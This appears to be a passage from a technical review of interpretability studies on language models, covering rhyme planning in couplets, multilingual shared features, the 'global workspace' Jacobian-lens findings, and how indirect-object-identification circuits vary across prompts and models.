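Linear probes are simple classifiers that can show what information an activation contains. Each probe learned from 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from the activation at one position and layer. In the largest model of each family, the newline probe was clearly more accurate than a probe one token later. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guesses from word frequencies. The models therefore store special information about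 the rhyme at the newline.

To find out whether the models use it, Ma and Rui patched activations between five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differed only in their last word, such as "dark" and "night", which are close in meaning but need different rhymes. They ran the model on one line, replaced its newline vector at one layer with the vector from the other line, and sampled 20 continuations. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of continuations rhymed with the other line (95% interval 48–78%).

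In the other 13 models, at most 7% of continuations took the other rhyme, even when Ma and Rui replaced the newline vector at every layer at once, compared with 67% for Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the vectors at the last word changed the rhyme in 75–76% of continuations in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. These two models therefore encode the rhyme at the newline but get it from the last word when they produce the rhyming word. One explanation is that attention heads at the newline routinely copy information from the word before it, but no later position reads the copy. Probes can't distinguish an unused copy from a plan that the model uses later.

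Gemma-3-27B gets the rhyme from the last word of the first line in its early layers and from the newline in later ones. Patching the last word is very effective in the early layers but much less so from about layer 30, where patching the newline begins to work. By then, attention heads have copied the rhyme information to the newline, and the model can use it from there when writing the second line.

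Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. They replaced the vector at the last word, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of continuations, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire newline vector. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and patching the MLP blocks had no measurable effect. Neither did patching any single head, so an analysis of one head at a time would have missed the transfer. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and its uncertainty interval extends above 100%.

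### Can the newline drive the rhyme, and does it normally?

Steering and patching mostly agree when compared at the same position. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, and patching there also worked in all but the smallest models. At the newline, patching did almost nothing in 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested. Their steering results at the newline followed the same pattern. Steering produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of cases in the relevant layers of Gemma-3-27B and had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

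Steering and patching still support different conclusions. Steering can push an activation to a value it never has in normal use, so success shows only that the node can drive the output. Patching inserts a value that the model produced on a similar prompt. If that value has no effect, the model probably doesn't rely on the node in the normal run, unless another node can take over. If it has an effect, that is stronger evidence than steering gives that the model normally uses the node, but it isn't conclusive. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that the rhyme at the newline matters only when a researcher puts a different one there.

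Jacopin got conflicting results from two interventions at the same token, so position can't explain the difference. He studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with features from cross-layer transcoders. In one prompt, a line ends in "about" and Gemma has to finish "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when he did this at the final token of the prompt, but stayed at roughly 5 in 100 million at every other token. Yet when he patched the entire residual vector at that final token from a prompt with another rhyme, the model never produced the rhyme he wanted, although the logit of its original choice fell by 9.72. Successful steering here is therefore weak evidence about how Gemma normally chooses its rhymes.

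Jacopin first presented the spike at the final token as a replication of the finding in Haiku. In a corrected version from July 2026, he reports that the newline has no causal effect in either small model. The position matters because the final token of his prompts comes immediately before the rhyme, when the rest of the line is already written. Nothing the model computes at that token can have guided those earlier words. He uses the word "prolepsis" for a model that commits to an answer in its early layers and doesn't correct it in later ones, which a model could do even if it improvised every word.

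Removing information tests what a model normally uses more directly than inserting it does. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions in Gemma3 27B from attending to the newline, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. If the newline and the last word indicate different rhymes, the model usually uses the one from the newline, but it can use the last word when the newline is unavailable. Blocking only the newline would have suggested that it plays little part.

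### The words in between

Even where the newline controls the rhyme, it may not guide the words that lead up to the rhyme word. The most direct test is to score those earlier words on forced text, but few of the studies did this.

| Study | Models | Words scored on the same text with and without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study of Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | In effect, only the first word that changed ("like") |
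| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | None beyond the first word that changed; the model rewrote the rest |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | The article in the "accountant" task; no middle words of couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | All words of the second line |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | None; they counted rhymes in new continuations |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | The final word |

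Nainani and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming problems, where it planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching from one token to the next. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which has index 1 in code. It was about to write a comma, followed by the instruction that contains the 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the 1 never appeared. The text before the comma was the same in both runs, so the feature affected the comma. But the missing 1 adds little evidence, because the closed bracket left no place for it. Forcing the comma with the feature still suppressed, and then measuring the probability of "1", would show whether the feature supports both tokens.

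Maar and colleagues took second lines that each model had written without steering and fed them back in, once normally and once with the steering vector at the end of the first line. At every word, they compared the model's predictions in the two runs. One of their measures was how often the most likely next token changed. Another was how often the KL divergence exceeded 1. This number measures how far two probability distributions are apart:

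KL = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the probability of token i in the normal run and q_i is its probability with steering. If the model normally gives "it" 90% and "all" 10%, and steering changes these to 20% and 80%, the divergence with natural logarithms is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15, so this position would count.

In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme towards "-ight" changed the most likely word after "Now", the first word of the second line, from "it" to "all". By the next comma, the divergence was above 1. The rhyme can therefore influence the model's predictions long before the end of the line, even when the text stays the same. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

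For most models, however, this result comes from steering at the last word of the first line, because Maar and colleagues used whichever position steered the model most strongly. The result shows that these models use the rhyme sound early in the second line, but not that they chose a rhyme at the newline. The exceptions are Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where steering at the newline gave similar results to steering at the last word. In these two, the computation at the newline probably influences some of the words before the rhyme.

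Maar and colleagues also tested whether these words lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. In every model, the new last word fitted the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding that steered lines don't prepare for the new rhyme, and both studies included Qwen3 models. However, Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, which may have promoted the new rhyme so strongly that it hid any effect of the line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest the rhyme, which probably makes their test more sensitive to weak backward planning.

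The researchers used a question about lost keys to separate the effect of a written word from that of the activation behind it. They gave Gemma3 27B a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost and the answer began "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the text without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone therefore did not cause the wrong number, and the steered activation probably affected both words. This was one of the prompts where steering worked best, and on most others it rarely changed the number.

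Maar and colleagues studied how a planned rhyme affects the words before it in Gemma2 9B. They steered at the newline and looked for places in the second line where the model's next-word prediction changed sharply. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continues with "every trick", but with steering towards "-ain" it favors "sun and rain". Steering raised the logit of "sun" minus that of "every" from −2.6 to 5.48. When the researchers instead replaced only the outputs of two attention heads with their outputs under steering, the difference rose to 4.61, 89% of the full effect. In three other couplets, the same heads accounted for 59–93% of the effect.

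These two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline from every position in the second line. But what they copy significantly changes the prediction at only a few positions, usually towards the end. So in Gemma2 9B, the newline is a shared node for the rhyme and some of the words that prepare for it, but has little effect on many of the other words.

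## The same question in three languages

The words of a couplet can share an activation because they belong to one text. When someone asks the same question in English, French and Chinese, the answers come from separate runs, so they can share features but not activations. Anthropic described two possibilities, either a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel or a common core shared by all the languages.

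Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a core in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which is also the source of the carrot couplet. They gave the model the same prompt in three languages, asking for the opposite of "small", "petit" and "小". The natural answers are "large" or "big" in English, "grand" in French and "大" in Chinese.

### What the three graphs have in common

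In all three graphs, features for smallness are active in early layers at the word asked about, and features for antonyms are active in the middle layers at the last token of the prompt. Both groups lead to features for saying "large". Many features in both groups respond to the same idea in several languages. The model first has to map the tokens to these features. The French word "contraire", for example, is split into several tokens, which together activate abstract features that the other languages also use.

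Language-specific features form a parallel path. In the first few layers, at the last token, some features respond, for example, to an opening quotation mark in French text or to the beginning of a Chinese document. They indicate the language and later help activate features for saying "large" in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues put 27 features into the groups they labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. The count of 20 probably overstates the sharing, because a feature can be active without much affecting the answer. The count of 10 may understate it, because it leaves out any feature that falls just below the pruning threshold in one language. Both counts include only features already grouped as multilingual, so neither gives the shared fraction of the whole circuit.

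They also measured overlap on a larger set of texts, using paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated

overlap = (features active on both texts) / (features active on either text)

If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 80 on its translation and 60 on both, the overlap is 60 / 120, or 0.5. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages were the baseline. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often active in both. Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. The two models have separate transcoders, so part of this difference may come from how each transcoder divides the activations into features. The measure also counts a feature as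 overlapping if it is active anywhere in both paragraphs, even if the model uses it for different purposes.

Two other studies suggest that the pattern isn't unique to Haiku. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese in multilingual and monolingual models and found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages use the same grammatical process. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and examined them with cross-layer transcoders. The features were highly similar across languages, and language-specific processing appeared in later layers. Models trained without any English had the same shared structure.

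### Swapping the task, the word and the language

Lindsey and colleagues treat the computation as having three parts: the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. They replaced the features for one part at a time without changing the prompt.

| Features replaced | Where | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym by synonym | middle layers, last token | an English synonym of "small" | a French synonym | a Chinese synonym |
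| Small by hot | early layers, the word asked about | the English opposite of "hot" | the French opposite | the Chinese opposite |
| One language by another | first few layers, last token | the opposite of "small" in the new language | the same | the same |

In the first two experiments, the inserted features came from English prompts. The synonym features came from a prompt that asked for a synonym of "small", but they produced a French word when inserted into the French run. The researchers had to set them to six times their activation on the English prompt, well outside normal use. But in all three languages, the new answer became more likely than the original at about four times the English activation, which suggests that the model responds to these features about equally strongly in each language.

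The swaps are better evidence of sharing than the overlap counts, because a feature that is active in all three languages may affect only one of the answers. They are also better evidence than a drop in all three scores, because general damage could cause that drop but would be unlikely to produce the right synonym in each language. If French had its own antonym circuit that did not use the English features, the model should still answer "grand" when those features are suppressed, and inserting English synonym features should have no systematic effect.

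Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't choose groups to get the results they wanted. The swaps support a shared group of features, though some of these features may matter more in one language than in another.

### What stays separate, and what nobody tested

The features that track the language and produce its words remain separate, and the model handles English differently from the other languages. The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Features for English quotation marks work mostly by suppressing other features that would lower the score of "large" in English and raise the scores of its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues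 conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

The researchers didn't test for a bypass, for example by asking for a synonym in French while holding the antonym features at their old values. They also didn't remove these features together with possible backups to see whether other features could do the same job. A French antonym circuit that normally contributes little could exist alongside the shared one, and an insertion at six times the usual strength might overpower it.

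The graphs also miss an important link, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed and the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend. The swaps show that the antonym features affect all three answers, but they don't show that the same heads carry the effect in each language.

Finally, this example covers one question about one adjective. Lindsey and colleagues report only their successes, and they say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

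### Directions that many computations can read

The antonym features serve the same operation in three languages. A more general kind of sharing would be a representation that can serve many different operations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain's many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

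Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual vector would change the final residual vectors at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t, for t' ≥ t

Here h_l,t is the residual vector at layer l and position t, and J_l is a matrix. Normalisation aside, the score of token i is

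lens_i = u_i · (J_l h_l,t)

This is the formula for the logit, with J_l h_l,t in place of the final vector r. The averaging is meant to filter out effects that an activation has only in one particular text. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The method gives every token a direction at each layer. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' term for the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of the variance.

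To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swap the amounts of two of them in an activation. If it contains 4 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", the swap gives it 0.5 of "France" and 4 of "China" and changes nothing else. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this one, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

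One of their examples repeats the antonym question. When the model had to give the opposite of "小" (small) in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" scored high in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from "大" (big) to "长" (long). So directions defined by English words controlled a Chinese answer, in a newer model and with a different method. But the example covers only Chinese, so it doesn't show that the same swap would work in English or French.

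### One swap, many questions

In the experiment closest to a test of sharing, Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap to different questions about the same thing. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

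The results differed greatly by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. It tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly present. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in J-space directions that don't match single words. The claim that one direction serves many questions is well supported for countries but much less so for the other categories.

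Unlike the antonym study, this one also tested whether the effect could bypass the J-space. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers estimated the direction of the unspoken intermediate, such as China, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They divided it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, which holds most of the variance. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its normal value, the figure fell to 6%. For these questions, little of the effect seems to bypass the J-space.

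Other outputs do have a bypass. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, each with a question, and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one over the words of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The "Spanish" direction scored high in all these tasks, so a researcher who looked only at which directions were active would have wrongly concluded that all the outputs used it. The swap left the passage unchanged, and the model may have used activations there to continue in Spanish.

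Line length gave a similar result. When the model had to continue a passage with lines of regular length, replacing character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. The same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65 when it had to report the count. In this case, number words appeared in the lens only when the question required them.

### One activation or one format?

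These experiments show that the model can use the same direction to answer different questions, but not that it uses the same activation for several outputs, because each question was a separate run. The researchers also made the swap at every position over a range of layers, which changes many activations at once.

The lens can't settle this either, because it averages effects over many texts and later positions. A direction could score high on average even if each activation along it affected only one output. A direct test would swap the direction only in a shared opening that names France, then score the answers after continuations such as "Its capital is" and "Its currency is".

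Two experiments come closer, because they follow several outputs within one run. In a couplet whose first line ends in "night", swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap affected "morning" before the rhyme was in the text. But the swap applied at every position, and once the model had written "morning", that word may have led to "light". In the other experiment, the researchers inserted a "lightning" direction throughout the user's message and asked the model to report any thought that someone had implanted. The model named lightning when it came to identify the thought, but the insertion didn't make it say the word earlier in its answer. So an activation can be available to many later outputs but noticeably affect only one.

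Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of sharing in the weights. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads was especially good at copying these directions to later positions. Removing the top 1% of such heads left 67% of the 25 highest-scoring words at each position in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads. It also reduced the rate at which the model reported an inserted thought from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it. This is good evidence that the model has the means to make one activation available to many computations. The amplification test couldn't show how many of them use it on a given prompt, because it fed each direction to the MLP block without the rest of a normal activation.

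### Criticism and replies

Most of the published criticism concerns the comparison with a global workspace. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises the objections of the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He also points out that an older method, the logit lens, finds much of the same structure by applying the output directions to earlier layers without the correction J_l. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded substantially more often.

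Hoel's third objection is that the researchers chose the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the results. They concede this for the upper boundary but support the lower one with a test that doesn't rely on the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way up switched sharply to one country or the other. The lens's output also becomes readable at about that depth.

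They added this experiment after Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, objected that the paper hadn't shown all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache call the findings a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), but they list several differences from the brain. One is that the J-space has no dedicated units, since its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. A circuit map of whole components could therefore miss the J-space entirely.

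Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he writes that the method clearly finds something significant but that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analyses.

Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the J-space's capacity, since 25 active directions seemed too many for a workspace. A further analysis found that only about six unrelated words from a list were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and do a sum while copying a sentence, the concept and the sum rarely appeared at the same token. Where one was present, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a control that combined separate runs. If this holds more widely, unrelated information used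 for different outputs may often have to come from different positions, even if the outputs all depend on the same kind of direction.

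## One task, many prompts: who received the drink

The antonym example asked the same question in different languages. A smaller change keeps the language and alters only the wording or the order of two names. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and so should the same sentence with "Mary and John" in place of "John and Mary". Most people would call this one task, but it is less clear whether a model uses the same circuit for both prompts.

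### The circuit from 2022

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The paper identified 26 heads that together follow a simple procedure: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and write the other. For the sentence with "John and Mary", the heads do the following.

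| Type of head | Looks from | Looks at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | first "John" | record which word came before |
| Induction heads | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | also mark the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | make later heads attend less to "John" |
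| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | copy the name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | take over if a researcher removes the name movers |

The "S" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink. The circuit is hard to describe as a single path because the model has two ways to notice that "John" is repeated and spare heads for copying the name.

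Wang and colleagues used prompts with both name orders and presented one circuit for all of them. The circuit became a standard test case for methods that search for circuits automatically, and later work found that another task uses much of the same circuit. But one circuit for a whole set of prompts may not describe how the model handles each of them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that this circuit can fail systematically on certain kinds of ordinary input.

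### A circuit for each prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoided averaging across prompts by tracing a separate circuit for each one. Their method starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it looks for what made the head attend where it did.

Like the QK attributions that Kamath and colleagues used, the method splits up a head's attention score. Suppose the head looks from position d at position s, and the residual vectors there are x_d and x_s. The head's weights can be written as a set of paired directions, so that

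score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of directions and σ_k is its strength. Since x_d is the sum of earlier components' outputs, the score breaks down further into one term for each component and direction. Franco and colleagues call the part of a component's output that lies along one of these directions a signal.

A signal matters only if it raises one position's score relative to the others. In an invented example, a head at "to" has scores of 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "store". After softmax, "Mary" gets 84% of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to the score of "Mary" reduces this to 42%. Removing a signal that adds 2 to all three scores leaves the attention unchanged, although it contributes just as much to the score of "Mary". Franco and colleagues therefore rank signals by their estimated effect on the attention after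 softmax. They subtract the highest-ranked signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold of 2.5 times an even share, which is about 17% for 15 tokens.

The subtracted signals become edges of the circuit, and the method next traces the heads that wrote them. It does the same for x_s. It needs only one run of the model on one prompt, with no transcoder or contrasting prompt. It doesn't explain why an MLP block wrote a signal, so part of the computation remains unexplained, much as it does with an error node. On this task, the circuits for GPT-2 small had an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges.

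Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient, Mary, is named first in recipient-first prompts ("Mary and John") and second in recipient-second prompts ("John and Mary"). They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges they shared by the number found in at least one of them. An edge counted as shared only if it linked the same two components along the same direction. They then repeatedly merged the most similar circuits into groups.

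The circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference within each group. The comparison leaves out positions, so the groups can't simply reflect the names having swapped places. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups that matched the wording and mostly not the name order. In Gemma-2-2B, neither the order nor the wording divided the circuits sharply.

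### What differs between the two name orders

Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small and compared the signals each head received, to find out what separates the groups. Many heads received nearly the same signals in both circuits. The clearest exception was head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers from 2022. The signals it received at "to" had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The signals at the names had a similarity close to zero.

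A language model then labelled the signals from texts in which they were strong. The recipient-second example was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads wrote a signal on "Kelly" that the labelling model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal on "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the two matched. In the recipient-first example, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the signals had vaguer labels, such as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. The model being studied also marked the recipient as a proper noun in both examples, and five MLP blocks contributed to this both times.

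If the labels are right, head 9.9 does the same job in both circuits but finds the name in different ways. The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. The texts behind the "second item" label are mostly computer code and formulas with pairs such as x and y or 1 and 2. The detailed comparison also covers only one prompt for each order. Franco and colleagues tested labels on a larger sample of signals by checking whether a second language model could use them to distinguish texts with a strong signal from random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% of those in Gemma-2-2B were. They call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

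The negative similarity may also have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads, which include head 8.6, mainly pass on the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, its identity. Suppose a single direction represents the order, with positive values when the recipient came second and negative values when the recipient came first. One mechanism would then produce opposite signals for the two orders. Two findings count against this being the whole explanation. A pure reversal should also have made the signals at the names opposite, but they were unrelated. It would also use the same edges and directions for both orders, so it shouldn't have produced two groups.

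Comparing the same two circuits only by their lists of heads would make them look more alike in some ways and less alike in others than they are. Head 9.9 would count as a similarity because it is in both circuits, but it receives different input in each. Head 3.2 in the recipient-second circuit and head 4.7 in the recipient-first circuit would count as a difference because their numbers don't match, but they receive closely matching signals.

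Some groups may form for trivial reasons. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared prompts about two people "working at" a place with prompts about two people "commuting to" one. The two circuits mostly used the same heads in the same way. However, the "commuting to" prompts contain "to" twice, and head 4.5, which both circuits use for the repeated name, also marked the repeated "to", apparently to help the model tell the two apart. This extra step hardly amounts to a different way of finding the recipient.

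Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in all four languages. Its circuits divided first by name order and then by language, so swapping the two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did. Gemma-2-2B also reused its components, but its circuits grouped by language rather than name order. In both models, languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma), though four languages give only six pairs to compare. A model can therefore use the same component in several languages even when that component receives partly different signals in each.

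### Model, method or unit

Rai and colleagues got a different result for the two name orders in larger models. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered on each prompt, kept the connections that accounted for 99% of the total, and grouped prompts with similar connections into clusters. They also included passive sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by". In Qwen2.5-7B, the two orders shared a cluster, separate from the passive sentences. The pattern was nearly the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the passive sentences were in a cluster of their own.

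Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small too, and most recipient-first prompts fell into one cluster and most recipient-second prompts into another, roughly as Franco and colleagues had found. The method alone therefore can't explain why GPT-2 small looks different. Franco and colleagues also got three different patterns from three models using the same method, prompts and unit, so the model matters. Size isn't the only reason for the differences, since GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are about equally large.

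The unit of comparison may still matter for Qwen and Llama. Franco and colleagues repeated their comparison using whole components, then the connections between them, then separate directions within each connection. The groups tended to become clearer at each step. Rai and colleagues stopped at connections, so their clustering would miss a difference in the signals that travel along them.

The choice of prompts could also hide a division between the two orders. Rai and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at three for this comparison, to match the three kinds of sentence. If the passive sentences differ from the others more than the two orders differ from each other, the clustering may draw its boundaries around or among the passives and miss a difference between the orders. A simple check would be to remove the passives and ask for two clusters. Tracing signals in Qwen and Llama would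 be a better check, since GPT-2 small is the only model in both studies.

Clusters depend on such choices, so it helps to test what the circuits can do. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from each kind of prompt, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on the other kinds. A score of 1 again means the circuit matches the full model. Scores in brackets are for circuits tested on the same kind of prompt they were extracted from.

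| Model and method | Recipient-first circuit on recipient-second prompts | Recipient-second circuit on recipient-first prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, estimated effects | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.59) |
| GPT-2 small, direct ablation | 0.54 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.87) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, estimated effects | 0.85 (0.99) | 1.01 (0.85) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, estimated effects | 0.86 (0.90) | 0.95 (0.96) |

In GPT-2 small, the recipient-first circuit works much worse on recipient-second prompts, while the recipient-second circuit works about as well on recipient-first prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. This happens whether the researchers estimate each connection's effect or ablate the connection directly, so it is probably not an artefact of the estimates. The difference also fits the labels. If recipient-second prompts use an extra path to mark the second item, a circuit found on recipient-first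 prompts would lack that path. A circuit found on recipient-second prompts could contain it, along with enough of the more general path to handle both orders.

Llama shows a weaker version of the same asymmetry, although its two orders share a cluster. In Qwen, the two orders' circuits are almost interchangeable. Qwen's passive sentences form their own cluster, but their circuit scores 1.10 and 1.02 on the two active orders, higher than those orders' own circuits. So whether prompts share a cluster doesn't reliably show whether their circuits are interchangeable.

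Rai and colleagues found a clearer sign of different mechanisms when they replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In all three models, the circuit for names did significantly worse on letters than the circuit for letters did, and vice versa. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for letters. On names, the circuit for letters scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names. Each circuit still preserved more than half of the behaviour on the other prompts, so the two mechanisms probably share a substantial part.

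Such mutual failures were rare. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt types across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other type's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Their clustering separated the two types in all seven of these pairs. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently more informative than dividing the prompts at random, which is another reason not to infer much from which prompt types share a cluster.

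### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly whether different-looking circuits compute different things. The task is even simpler than finding the recipient. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. The researchers changed only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands, from rare to frequent, plus a control sample that followed the natural frequencies. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

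The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Three further tests found no special mechanism for rare words, so the researchers call the appearance of one in the graphs "phantom specialization".

The researchers tested whether connections specific to one band helped only on that band, and found that they helped on the others too. They then kept only the connections that most bands had in common. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Finally, they swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and the model could use either. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits, connections that transferred broadly, and a core that accounted for nearly all of the performance.

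A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check that they could, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models relied on different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, the method found circuits that differed both in their connections and in what they could do.

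When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections the search rejected. This raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With this scoring, almost any circuit would seem to work on almost any prompt, so a successful transfer would mean little.

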